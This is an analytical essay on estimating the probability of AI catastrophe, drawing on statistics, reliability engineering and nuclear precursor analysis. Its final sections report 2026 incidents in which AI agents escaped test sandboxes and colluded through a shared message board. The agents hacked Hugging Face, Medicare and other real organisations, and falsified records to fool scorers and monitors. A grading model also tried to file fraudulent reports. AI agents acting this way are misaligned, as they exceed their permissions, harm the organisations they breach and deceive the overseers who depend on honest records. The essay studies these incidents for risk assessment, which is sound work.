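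Researchers have also tried rewarding forecasters for predicting one another's answers, which avoids waiting until 2100 to score them. In tests on the effects of COVID-19 policies, this worked about as well as ordinary scoring. But if everyone in a group shares a bias, the method rewards them for sharing it. The published tournament medians could make this worse, because future forecasters may start from them and adjust only slightly.

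### The chance that the argument is wrong

Very low estimates have a further problem, which Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about the safety of particle colliders. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, they pointed out, the chance that the argument contains a mistake is usually far higher than that. The total probability has two parts:

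P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

In an invented example, an argument puts the risk from some AI system at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 5 per cent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes about 0.000001 to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.0005. The total is about one in 2,000, and 99.8 per cent of it comes from the chance of a flaw. Refining the argument until it gives one in a billion would barely change the total, but if a check by independent experts halved the chance of a flaw, the total would nearly halve.

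Such a mistake happened in 1954, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo. Its designers had predicted a force of about 6 megatons, but it exploded with 15 because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the fuel as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Allowing for error also lowers very high estimates, but by much less. If an argument implies a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe, has a 10 per cent chance of being flawed, and would leave a 5 per cent risk if it were, the total is still about 90 per cent. In the earlier example, a much smaller chance of error made the risk 500 times as high. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's point therefore counts most against claims that the danger is negligible. It doesn't support any particular number, though, because someone has to guess how likely a flaw is and how high the risk would be if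 there were one. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is itself flawed.

### Carrying the threshold through

The same arithmetic shows how much depends on the threshold for runaway self-improvement. Tadepalli's simulations produced an explosion 49 per cent of the time. That figure is not a probability, but anyone who used it as one would still have to multiply it by the chance of disaster if an explosion happened. People could reasonably put that chance anywhere from 1 to 50 per cent, so the estimated probability of catastrophe would range from about 0.5 to 25 per cent.

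All of that fiftyfold range comes from the second number, the probability of catastrophe if an explosion happens. If researchers proved that an explosion was certain, both ends of the range would roughly double, to 1 and 50 per cent, and the range would still be fiftyfold. Proving that an explosion was impossible would be more useful because it would remove this route to disaster, but the risk of catastrophe without an explosion would remain. If that risk were 5 per cent, then with a 51 per cent chance of no explosion it would contribute about 2.6 points to the total (0.51 × 5), five times the low end of the range. Better measurements of AI research would help, but they can't replace knowledge of whether people could control what the research produces.

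Lohn thinks a single probability doesn't show this kind of ignorance and suggests reporting two other numbers. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and one has a star and two are blank. Your belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because you know of one star. The plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely lack one. If you assume stars are as common on the hidden sides as on the visible ones, the probability is 1/3.

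Two experts can both give a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe while having very different amounts of evidence. The first might have strong evidence on both sides, with 0.25 for catastrophe and 0.75 against. The second might have almost none, with 0.001 for, 0.003 against and 0.996 unknown. Their estimates match because the probability is the evidence for catastrophe divided by the total evidence for and against. If both experts then learned something that added 0.003 to the evidence against, the second's estimate would fall to 14 per cent and the first's would hardly change. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the concerned group could have had the same belief in catastrophe and differed only in how strong they thought the case against it was.

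This expresses ignorance more clearly, and asking experts how strong the evidence is on each side would take no extra effort. But as Lohn accepts, it doesn't make the numbers more accurate. The result also depends on the rule used to combine experts' answers. If one expert assigns 15 per cent to catastrophe and another assigns 20 per cent, and both assign the remainder to no catastrophe, one rule gives a plausibility of 4 per cent and another gives 32 per cent.

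### An unknown tail

Some people think policy shouldn't wait for a better estimate of the probability, because the worst outcomes matter so much. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the best-known mathematical version of this argument in a 2009 paper on climate change. When people have little data about extreme outcomes, they cannot rule out that such outcomes are fairly common. This possibility gives the distribution of losses a "fat tail", in which the probability of a loss falls more slowly than its size grows. Under certain assumptions, the expected loss is then infinite, a result Weitzman called the "dismal theorem".

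Suppose, for example, that a loss of 1 unit has a 10 per cent chance. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes it a hundred times less likely in the thin-tailed case, but only five times less likely in the fat-tailed case.

| Size of loss | Chance, thin tail | Contribution to expected loss | Chance, fat tail | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 2% | 0.2 |
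| 100 | 0.001% | 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001% | 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.8 |

With the thin tail, the expected loss settles at about 0.11, and ignoring the worst cases would barely change it. With the fat tail, the contributions to the expected loss keep doubling. If the largest possible loss is 1,000, more than half of the expected loss comes from an event with a chance of less than one in a thousand, so a forecaster could be right about all the ordinary outcomes and still miss most of the expected loss.

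William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the infinity comes from Weitzman's assumptions about how people value losses. In Weitzman's model, the harm from losing a little more grows without limit as people approach having nothing. A society that thought this way would spend almost everything it had to avoid a tiny chance of ruin, which no society does. Robert Pindyck objected that the infinity disappears if there is any limit to how bad a loss can be. Weitzman accepted that some limit must exist, but argued that the answer would then depend heavily on what it was. The table supports both points. The fat-tailed total is finite once there is a limit, but it rises from 0.7 to 3.1 when the largest possible loss rises from 100 to 10,000.

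For AI, the limit depends on whether people count only those now alive or also everyone who might live in the future. If they count only the living, roughly eight billion people, a 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, which would justify a very large effort but not an unlimited one. If they also count future people, the expected loss is so great that almost any probability of extinction would outweigh every other concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. Pindyck also makes a more practical objection, that a society faces several possible catastrophes at once, including pandemics and nuclear war. If each has an unknown tail, society cannot spend its whole budget on any one of them, and governments still have to compare their probabilities.

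## What a record without catastrophe can prove

AI has not caused a catastrophe so far, which is some evidence that it won't. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how closely the next AI systems resemble the ones people have already used.

### The rule of three and the rule of succession

Surgeons face a simpler version of the problem when they report a series of operations in which nobody died. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them that zero deaths does not mean zero risk. Under the "rule of three", if a complication has not happened in n patients, and n is above 30, the 95 per cent upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

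The rule gives the highest risk that would not make the clean record very surprising. If each operation has a probability p of killing the patient, the chance of n safe operations in a row is (1 − p)^n, which equals 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. A surgeon with 300 safe operations can therefore more or less rule out a death rate of 1 per cent, because at that rate a run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time. The surgeon cannot rule out a death rate of 1 in 200, which would produce the same record 22 per cent of the time.

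The result is a pessimistic limit, not a best guess. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that adding several such limits together gives an even more pessimistic figure. If none of ten possible complications has occurred in 300 operations, the limit for each is 1 per cent, and the ten limits add up to 10 per cent. But based on the same 300 operations, the limit for the risk of any of the ten occurring is also 1 per cent.

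For a best guess, people often use the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902). He supposed that every possible value of the unknown probability was equally plausible beforehand. After n successes and no failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is then

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next patient dies after 300 safe operations at 1 in 302. Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. He took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds that the sun would rise the next day at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise.

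### Russell's chicken

Both rules assume that the next trial will be like the earlier ones. Laplace noted that if somebody changes the coin before every throw, the earlier throws are no help in predicting the next.

Bertrand Russell gave the best-known warning in *On Induction*, a chapter of his 1912 book *The Problems of Philosophy*. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule, a chicken that had been fed for 100 days would put the chance of another meal at 101 in 102, and it would be most confident on the morning it died. Russell still thought that repetition makes an outcome more probable, but never certain, and that other knowledge can change the probability a great deal. If the chicken had known why farmers keep chickens, it would have thought its death more likely as it grew.

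Millions of safe conversations with a model too weak to overpower anyone are good evidence about similar models, but poor evidence about a model strong enough to do so. Some of the record should still carry over to stronger models, since the same companies build them by similar methods, but it is hard to know how much.

Judging a self-driving car by its safe record is much easier than judging self-improving AI that way. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) tried to calculate how far a car's safe record in winter is evidence that it will be safe in summer. They assumed 90 per cent confidence that summer driving is no more dangerous than winter driving, and took the worst case consistent with that and their other assumptions. A thousand safe winter scenarios could then replace only about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving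 helped less and less, because it could not show whether summer was as safe.

That was the same car in conditions its assessors had reason to think were easier. A new AI model is a different system, and people worry that its greater capability makes it more dangerous. Its predecessors' record should therefore count for less than the car's winter driving did.

### When passing more tests is a bad sign

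A long record can also mislead if the tests are too alike. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor who drops the usual assumption that tests are independent may eventually become less confident as a system passes more of them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. An assessor is 90 per cent sure that a system is good, meaning that it fails about once in 10,000 uses. A bad system fails about once in 100 uses, but the tests are so similar that it has a 99 per cent chance of passing all of them. After 10,000 passes in a row, the assessor's confidence that the system is good falls to 77 per cent, and after 30,000 it falls to 31 per cent. Even a good system should fail about three times in 30,000 tests, so a perfect record suggests that the tests keep missing the same fault.

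The effect disappears if the system might have no faults at all. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) gives the example of a nuclear reactor's protection system, which can be simple enough for an assessor to be 70 per cent confident that it has no faults. Such confidence would be hard to justify for a large language model. If an AI recognised tests and behaved well in all of them, the tests would be so alike that passing a thousand would provide almost no more evidence than passing one.

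Aircraft regulators deal with limited evidence by increasing exposure slowly. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) points out that Airbus A320s had made over 62 million flights, whereas an aircraft might make only about 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't show that the software will work for the aircraft's whole lifetime. But regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months of a small fleet, and six months of safe flying then helps to justify a larger one. AI companies could release their models in similar stages. This would help them less, though, because an A320 stays much the same for years, while a company may replace its best model within months.

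### A cliff at an unknown level

People disagree about whether each safe step in AI's progress makes the next one safer. The answer depends on what kind of danger they have in mind. In another invented example, there is a 20 per cent chance that one of the next ten levels of AI capability is a cliff, meaning a level at which AI causes a catastrophe. Each level is equally likely to be the cliff, so each has a 2 per cent chance, and there is an 80 per cent chance that there is no cliff.

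If AI passes five levels safely, we can rule out a cliff at any of them, which removes 10 percentage points of probability. Of the remaining 90 points, 10 are for a cliff at a later level and 80 are for no cliff at all. The chance that a cliff lies ahead is therefore 10/90, or 11 per cent, and the chance that it is at the next level is 2/90, or 2.2 per cent.

| Levels passed safely | Chance that a cliff lies ahead | Chance that the next level is the cliff |
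|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 14.9% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| 8 | 4.8% | 2.4% |

Optimists are right that five safe levels have nearly halved the total danger, but pessimists are also right that the next step is slightly more dangerous than the first was. Laplace gave an example with a larger increase. One of three urns holds only black balls, and the other two hold only white. Drawing a white ball from one urn raises the chance that the next urn is the black one from a third to a half.

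Optimists need a different assumption to show that the next step has also become safer. One such assumption is that there is a 20 per cent chance that AI is a dangerous technology, in which case every level has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The first step again carries a 2 per cent risk, but after five safe levels the risk of the next step falls to 1.3 per cent. It falls because all the levels share the same risk, which makes a safe level evidence about the rest, whereas with a cliff a safe level shows only that the cliff wasn't at that level.

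The assumption that the danger is spread evenly over ten levels also matters. Someone who agrees with MIRI that AI cannot overpower humanity until it is much stronger might put the whole 20 per cent on the last five levels. Passing the first five would then provide no reassurance, because the chance of a cliff would still be 20 per cent, including a 4 per cent chance that it comes at the next level.

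A record with no failures is much more reassuring if milder failures usually come before a catastrophe. For example, the spread could be even, as before, with an 80 per cent chance of a mild failure one level before the cliff and a 10 per cent chance of an unrelated one at any other level. After five levels with no failures of any kind, the chance that the next level is the cliff would be about 0.5 per cent, down from 2.2. If a mild failure appeared for the first time at the fifth level, the chance would rise to about 15 per cent.

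A misaligned AI that hid its intentions would remove this benefit. If a mild failure were no more likely before a cliff than before any other level, the absence of failures would not be evidence either way, and the figure would return to 2.2 per cent. Much of the disagreement about AI's safe record is therefore about whether a dangerous AI would fail visibly while it is still weak.

### Disasters that leave no witnesses

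People could not have found human extinction in their own past, however likely it was. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argued that survivors therefore underestimate the risk of catastrophes that would have killed them.

In their example, a giant volcanic eruption has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50 of those. With the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 with someone to study the rocks. Only 50 of them, or 9 per cent, would have evidence of an eruption. The true risk is 5.5 times as high. If an eruption always killed everyone, survivors would never find one in the record, however likely eruptions were.

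Ćirković and colleagues concluded that people should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history for events that would certainly wipe them out. They were writing mainly about natural hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, but they also listed AI as a risk to humanity's existence.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas rejects this argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that survivors on a dangerous planet would find unusually few eruptions, but points out that dangerous planets have far fewer survivors. Life's long survival is therefore evidence that the risk is low, and this exactly offsets the bias.

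The volcano example illustrates his reply. Suppose an eruption has a 50 per cent chance in each period on some planets and a 9 per cent chance on others. People are about 170 times as likely to survive ten periods on the safer kind. If the survivors find one eruption in their past, the odds move back towards the dangerous kind by a factor of about four. The evidence still favours the safer kind by about 40 to one, the same ratio as for a coin that lands heads once in ten throws, when its chance of heads is either 50 or 9 per cent.

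Thomas also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from a safe distance. The Martian could have seen humanity die out, so it can treat humanity's survival as evidence. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence about volcanoes, even though the human could not have been there to see extinction.

This seems right, although it depends on a view about how people should reason from their own existence, which Thomas admits is contentious. Some writers still defend the original argument. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, thinks survivors underestimate natural catastrophes, but that the Earth should still be habitable for at least millions of years in most plausible cases.

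The dispute has limited relevance to AI because it concerns only disasters that leave nobody to record them. If AI had killed a million people, the survivors would know, so both sides can treat the absence of such a disaster as ordinary evidence.

### Do small accidents predict large ones?

If the absence of small accidents can be reassuring, their number might also indicate how likely a large one is. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, made this idea famous in 1931. He reported that for every workplace accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the accidents at the bottom would also prevent the ones at the top.

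In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore separate this theory's claim that minor accidents outnumber serious ones in a regular pattern from its claim that both have similar causes. They tested the first claim with data from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that the pattern exists, although its shape depends on how researchers define severity. Less severe accidents were also weaker predictors of a later death at the same workplace. NIOSH, the US agency where Yorio worked, called the triangle "useful, yet complicated" in *The "safety triangle"* (2018).

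The evidence is less favorable to the claim about causes. The trade magazine ISHN noted that injuries at American workplaces had been falling steadily, yet deaths rose between 2003 and 2006 and the fatal injury rate did not change. In the late 1980s, General Motors' global safety director, Taubitz, noticed that the hazards killing workers were unrelated to those causing sprains and strains. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz recalled that senior managers' faith in the triangle was "a huge barrier" to getting them to see this.

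When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 people, managers were on board partly to congratulate the crew on a record of seven years without an injury serious enough to make anyone miss a day's work. Handling ladders and tools carefully helps prevent ordinary injuries, but it could do little to stop gas from rising through a badly sealed well.

A raw count of AI incidents has the same weakness. Chatbots that invent legal cases and agents that evade monitoring would both add to the total, but only the agents' behaviour has much in common with a takeover. A company could reduce its total by stopping its chatbots from inventing cases, even while the more dangerous problem of agents evading monitoring grew.

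### Near misses at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers learn more from small accidents by asking how close each one came to disaster. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency cooling water. They recovered in time, and the reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, so nobody was hurt. In March 1979 nearly the same sequence partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

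The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has since examined such "precursors" systematically. For each event, its analysts estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, leading to core damage. If a cooling system breaks down, for example, two backups may remain, one that fails once in 10 attempts and one that fails once in 100. The chance of core damage is then 1 in 1,000, as long as the backups fail independently.

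Adding up these chances can give an estimate for an accident that has never happened. Suppose a group of reactors has run for a combined 1,000 years without a meltdown. In that time, 20 events each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a meltdown, and one had a 1 in 100 chance. The total is 0.03 expected meltdowns in 1,000 years, or 3 in 100,000 years. Applying the rule of three to the clean record alone would exclude only rates above 3 in 1,000 years, which is a hundred times as high.

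The method depends on knowing how the plant works. Engineers can list its safeguards and test each pump many times, but even their estimates can be badly wrong if one cause disables several safeguards at once, as the flood did at Fukushima. AI researchers have no comparable list. When an AI agent gets out of a test environment, nobody can say with any precision how many safeguards remained to prevent a catastrophe, or how often each would have worked. The nuclear approach is still a better model for AI than Heinrich's triangle, because it focuses on the incidents that came closest to disaster and on what stopped them.

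### Failed predictions of doom

People have predicted disasters for centuries, and sceptics often treat fears about AI as the latest of these predictions. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, but harvests grew faster than he expected. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it. The company released the full version that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

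This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of doom. But some of the predictions may have failed because people acted on them. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, and very little broke when the year changed. Countries that had done much less also had few serious problems, so it is hard to say how much harm the repairs prevented.

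The record is also less informative about small risks than sceptics tend to assume. Under the rule of three, it would take about 300 failed predictions to rule out a 1 per cent chance that the next one is correct. All 300 would have to be comparable to the prediction about AI, and choosing a reference class is as hard here as for any other estimate. Most past warnings concerned technologies that could not plan or act on their own.

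Some people reply that every past prediction of extinction is bound to have failed, since nobody would be left to record a success. If Thomas is right, this reply doesn't work, because humanity's survival is still evidence that such predictions are usually wrong. Sceptics can fairly cite that evidence, but it doesn't prove that the risk is negligible.

Knowing how a possible danger works can be far better evidence about the risk than counting the times it did no harm. Laplace recalled that the comet of 1456 had spread terror through Europe. People lost their fear of it after Edmond Halley recognised it as the comet of 1531, 1607 and 1682 and predicted its return. Each harmless visit was some evidence that comets were not signs of divine anger, but the discovery that they obey the same laws as the planets was much stronger evidence.

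Failed predictions are also stronger evidence against the forecaster than against the danger. If somebody predicts catastrophe from every new technology, their latest warning carries no information, and a listener should estimate the probability from the other evidence. That estimate might be very low, but the forecaster's mistakes are not a reason to lower it.

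## What the AI incidents of 2026 say about larger ones

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several companies and at least one government, though nobody had intended it. The reported harm was small. People who expect warnings before a catastrophe can cite these incidents as the first warnings. Those who expect a sudden catastrophe reply that the agents were already reckless and only lacked the ability to do lasting damage.

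### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without the internet, and retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck on them found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal server, then a way onto the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

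The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents refused to take part. One hesitated because the target was outside its task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

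Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. The company detected the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the work. It then used an open-weight model instead. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that defenders need access to capable AI too.

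OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a team inside the company noticed in late May that an agent was using a message board and that agents were reaching the internet. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. The people leading the response did not know what the message board was, and wiped it only as a side effect of rebuilding the server. OpenAI restarted the tests, and agents had a new board running by 8 July. The company stopped the tests only after an alert on 19 July led it to discover that agents had also broken into its own research systems.

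METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they could study, which ended before the worst of the break-in at OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, and METR said it had marked any important redactions.

### Break-ins during other companies' tests

OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own tests for anything similar. Within a day it found three break-ins among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were instructed to attack a fictional target and told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed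 the attack.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, and the model then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation but stopped when it identified the target as real.

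Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures. In September, its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) took a harsher view. Anthropic had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger evidence that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The paper concluded that Claude had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. The research model's decision to stop looked like luck, since it continued the attack in most replays. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned tasks.

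The September assessment also added a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic's first search had missed. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions after testers had deliberately given it internet access.

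Meta then disclosed a similar case in early August (Veiga, 2026, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, which The Indian Express covered in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

### The Medicare portal

The most damaging delay involved a fairly minor breach. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs, but did not tell the agency in charge of Medicare until 10 September. It sent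 the news to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later.

OpenAI took 83 days to email the agency, which took another nine to tell the rest of the government, including the prime minister's office. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). The agent is not known to have reached anyone's medical records, and Albanese said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). Three other government systems may also have been affected (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026).

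### Reasons for optimism

These incidents roughly fit the view that visible failures come before serious ones. The agents were capable enough to break into real companies, but careless enough to leave a detailed record that included their plans and often their doubts about whether they had permission. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the investigation, notes in a summary that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An AI waiting for a chance to take over would hardly have exposed itself by attacking a well-known company over a test score, so the incidents are some evidence against the idea that current models are already hiding their intentions and waiting.

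Many of the causes were also fixable. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it had not run them on these tests. It calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In a later test, giving a model the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT cut its tendency to compromise infrastructure, in the best case more than 100-fold. Impossible tasks were another cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

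Newer models also did better. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did something similar about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models only did harm after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation.

### Reasons for pessimism

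Thirty per cent is still a lot. The agents were not usually trying to deceive people, but some of what they did could have. They researched ways to falsify their own records, and METR found fake entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. The fake entries were small, obvious and meant to fool the scorer, but investigators rely on the same records. One of Anthropic's new monitoring methods would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

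Training may have encouraged this behaviour. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run for the main model involved, and that the training then reinforced it. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), Yoshua Bengio points out that a scoring program rewards any cheating it fails to detect. If so, training favours the cheating that is hardest to detect. This is worrying because it could make visible failures rarer without making AI safer.

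What stopped each incident also matters, as it does in the analysis of near misses at nuclear plants. Many of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped early on 12 July, a week before OpenAI's alert, and METR doesn't know why. The public repository's own security software removed the package that Mythos 5 had uploaded. Nobody would choose to rely on either of these against a stronger model.

A warning shot is evidence of higher risk. In the earlier example with ten levels of capability, a first mild failure made the next level much more likely to be the cliff. Someone who believes that catastrophes come with warnings should therefore have become more worried during 2026, at least until the companies showed they had fixed the causes.

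The optimists seem to be right about the models of 2026, whose failures were visible and did limited harm. Those failures are much weaker evidence about a model strong enough to win a conflict with humans, because the carelessness and attempts to pass tests that caused them need not persist as AI improves. If there are fewer incidents in 2027, the reason could be better alignment or better concealment.

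### How quickly people responded

Warning shots prevent catastrophes only if they get people to change something in time. The table counts from 21 July, when OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face.

| Response | Time after 21 July |
|---|---|
| Anthropic starts searching its own tests | 2 days |
| Anthropic discloses three cases | 9 days |
| OpenAI and METR publish their investigations | 36 days |
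| OpenAI publishes its first cases under new disclosure rules | about 8 weeks |
| California sues OpenAI | 118 days |
| A Democratic House could hold hearings | over 5 months |

The companies acted fastest. By late August OpenAI had paused some training, tightened the isolation of its agents and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Anthropic later delayed training too, but this may not count as a response to the incidents, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it.

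Governments responded more slowly. California alleges in its lawsuit that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that AI can complete nearly doubles in 118 days, so the models were already well behind the best ones when the state sued. Australia set up a taskforce and a rapid review, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

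Two Democratic members of the US Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of other cases like the one at Hugging Face, and one of them said the company had refused to answer (Fortune, 2026). He promised hearings if his party won the House. The Democrats did win it, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), but they do not take control until January.

OpenAI did know of another case, in which its agents had been posting on a dormant German programming wiki since mid-May. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade and that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying it had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the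 ones we'd shared". OpenAI promised reporting rules the day after the researchers published. It disclosed the first six cases under those rules in September, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, and the total had reached 19 by mid-October.

The record supports a modest version of the warning-shot argument. One company's disclosure led its rivals to look for the same problem, which uncovered incidents that nobody had noticed. But the warnings inside OpenAI in May and early July did not prevent the attack, and OpenAI was open about the wiki only after outsiders had exposed it. Misbehaviour also continued after the fixes. On 6 October, an OpenAI model grading other models tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

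### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky predicted in 2017 that no event would make everyone agree that it was time to act. His essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts by describing a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm is useful mainly because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has too, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. He expected no equivalent before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived, and he expected experts to keep disagreeing about how close it was until very late.

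The break-ins are an imperfect test of this claim, which was about how near AGI was, not whether AI would misbehave. Still, they came fairly close to being an alarm. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" for the world. Few people disputed the basic facts, but observers disagreed about what they meant. In September Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. The next day President Trump played down the need for his administration to check AI development, though he accepted some regulation. Others emphasised that people had switched off some of the usual guardrails. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* has a section headed "17,600 actions do not make a rogue AI".

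So far Yudkowsky has been right that there is no agreed alarm. Companies can still take some steps without one. Anthropic, for example, could search its own transcripts without waiting for anyone to agree with it. But the lack of agreement is a serious obstacle to slowing the whole industry, because a company that stops alone may fall behind.

### What incident counts can measure

Dated records show how long companies take to find an incident and tell the public. In the wallet incident in the table, an OpenAI model used a stranger's wallet without permission to make a payment during a test.

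| Incident in 2026 | Happened | Company found it | Company's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | September |
| Anthropic's first three cases | from April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | by 12 August | 23 September |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | October |
| Hugging Face | from 11 July | 19 July | 21 July |

OpenAI took about a week to notice the noisiest attack, which involved hundreds of agents. The quieter incidents went unnoticed for up to seven months, and the companies found most of them by searching old records after the Hugging Face attack. An even quieter incident could easily be missing from the table.

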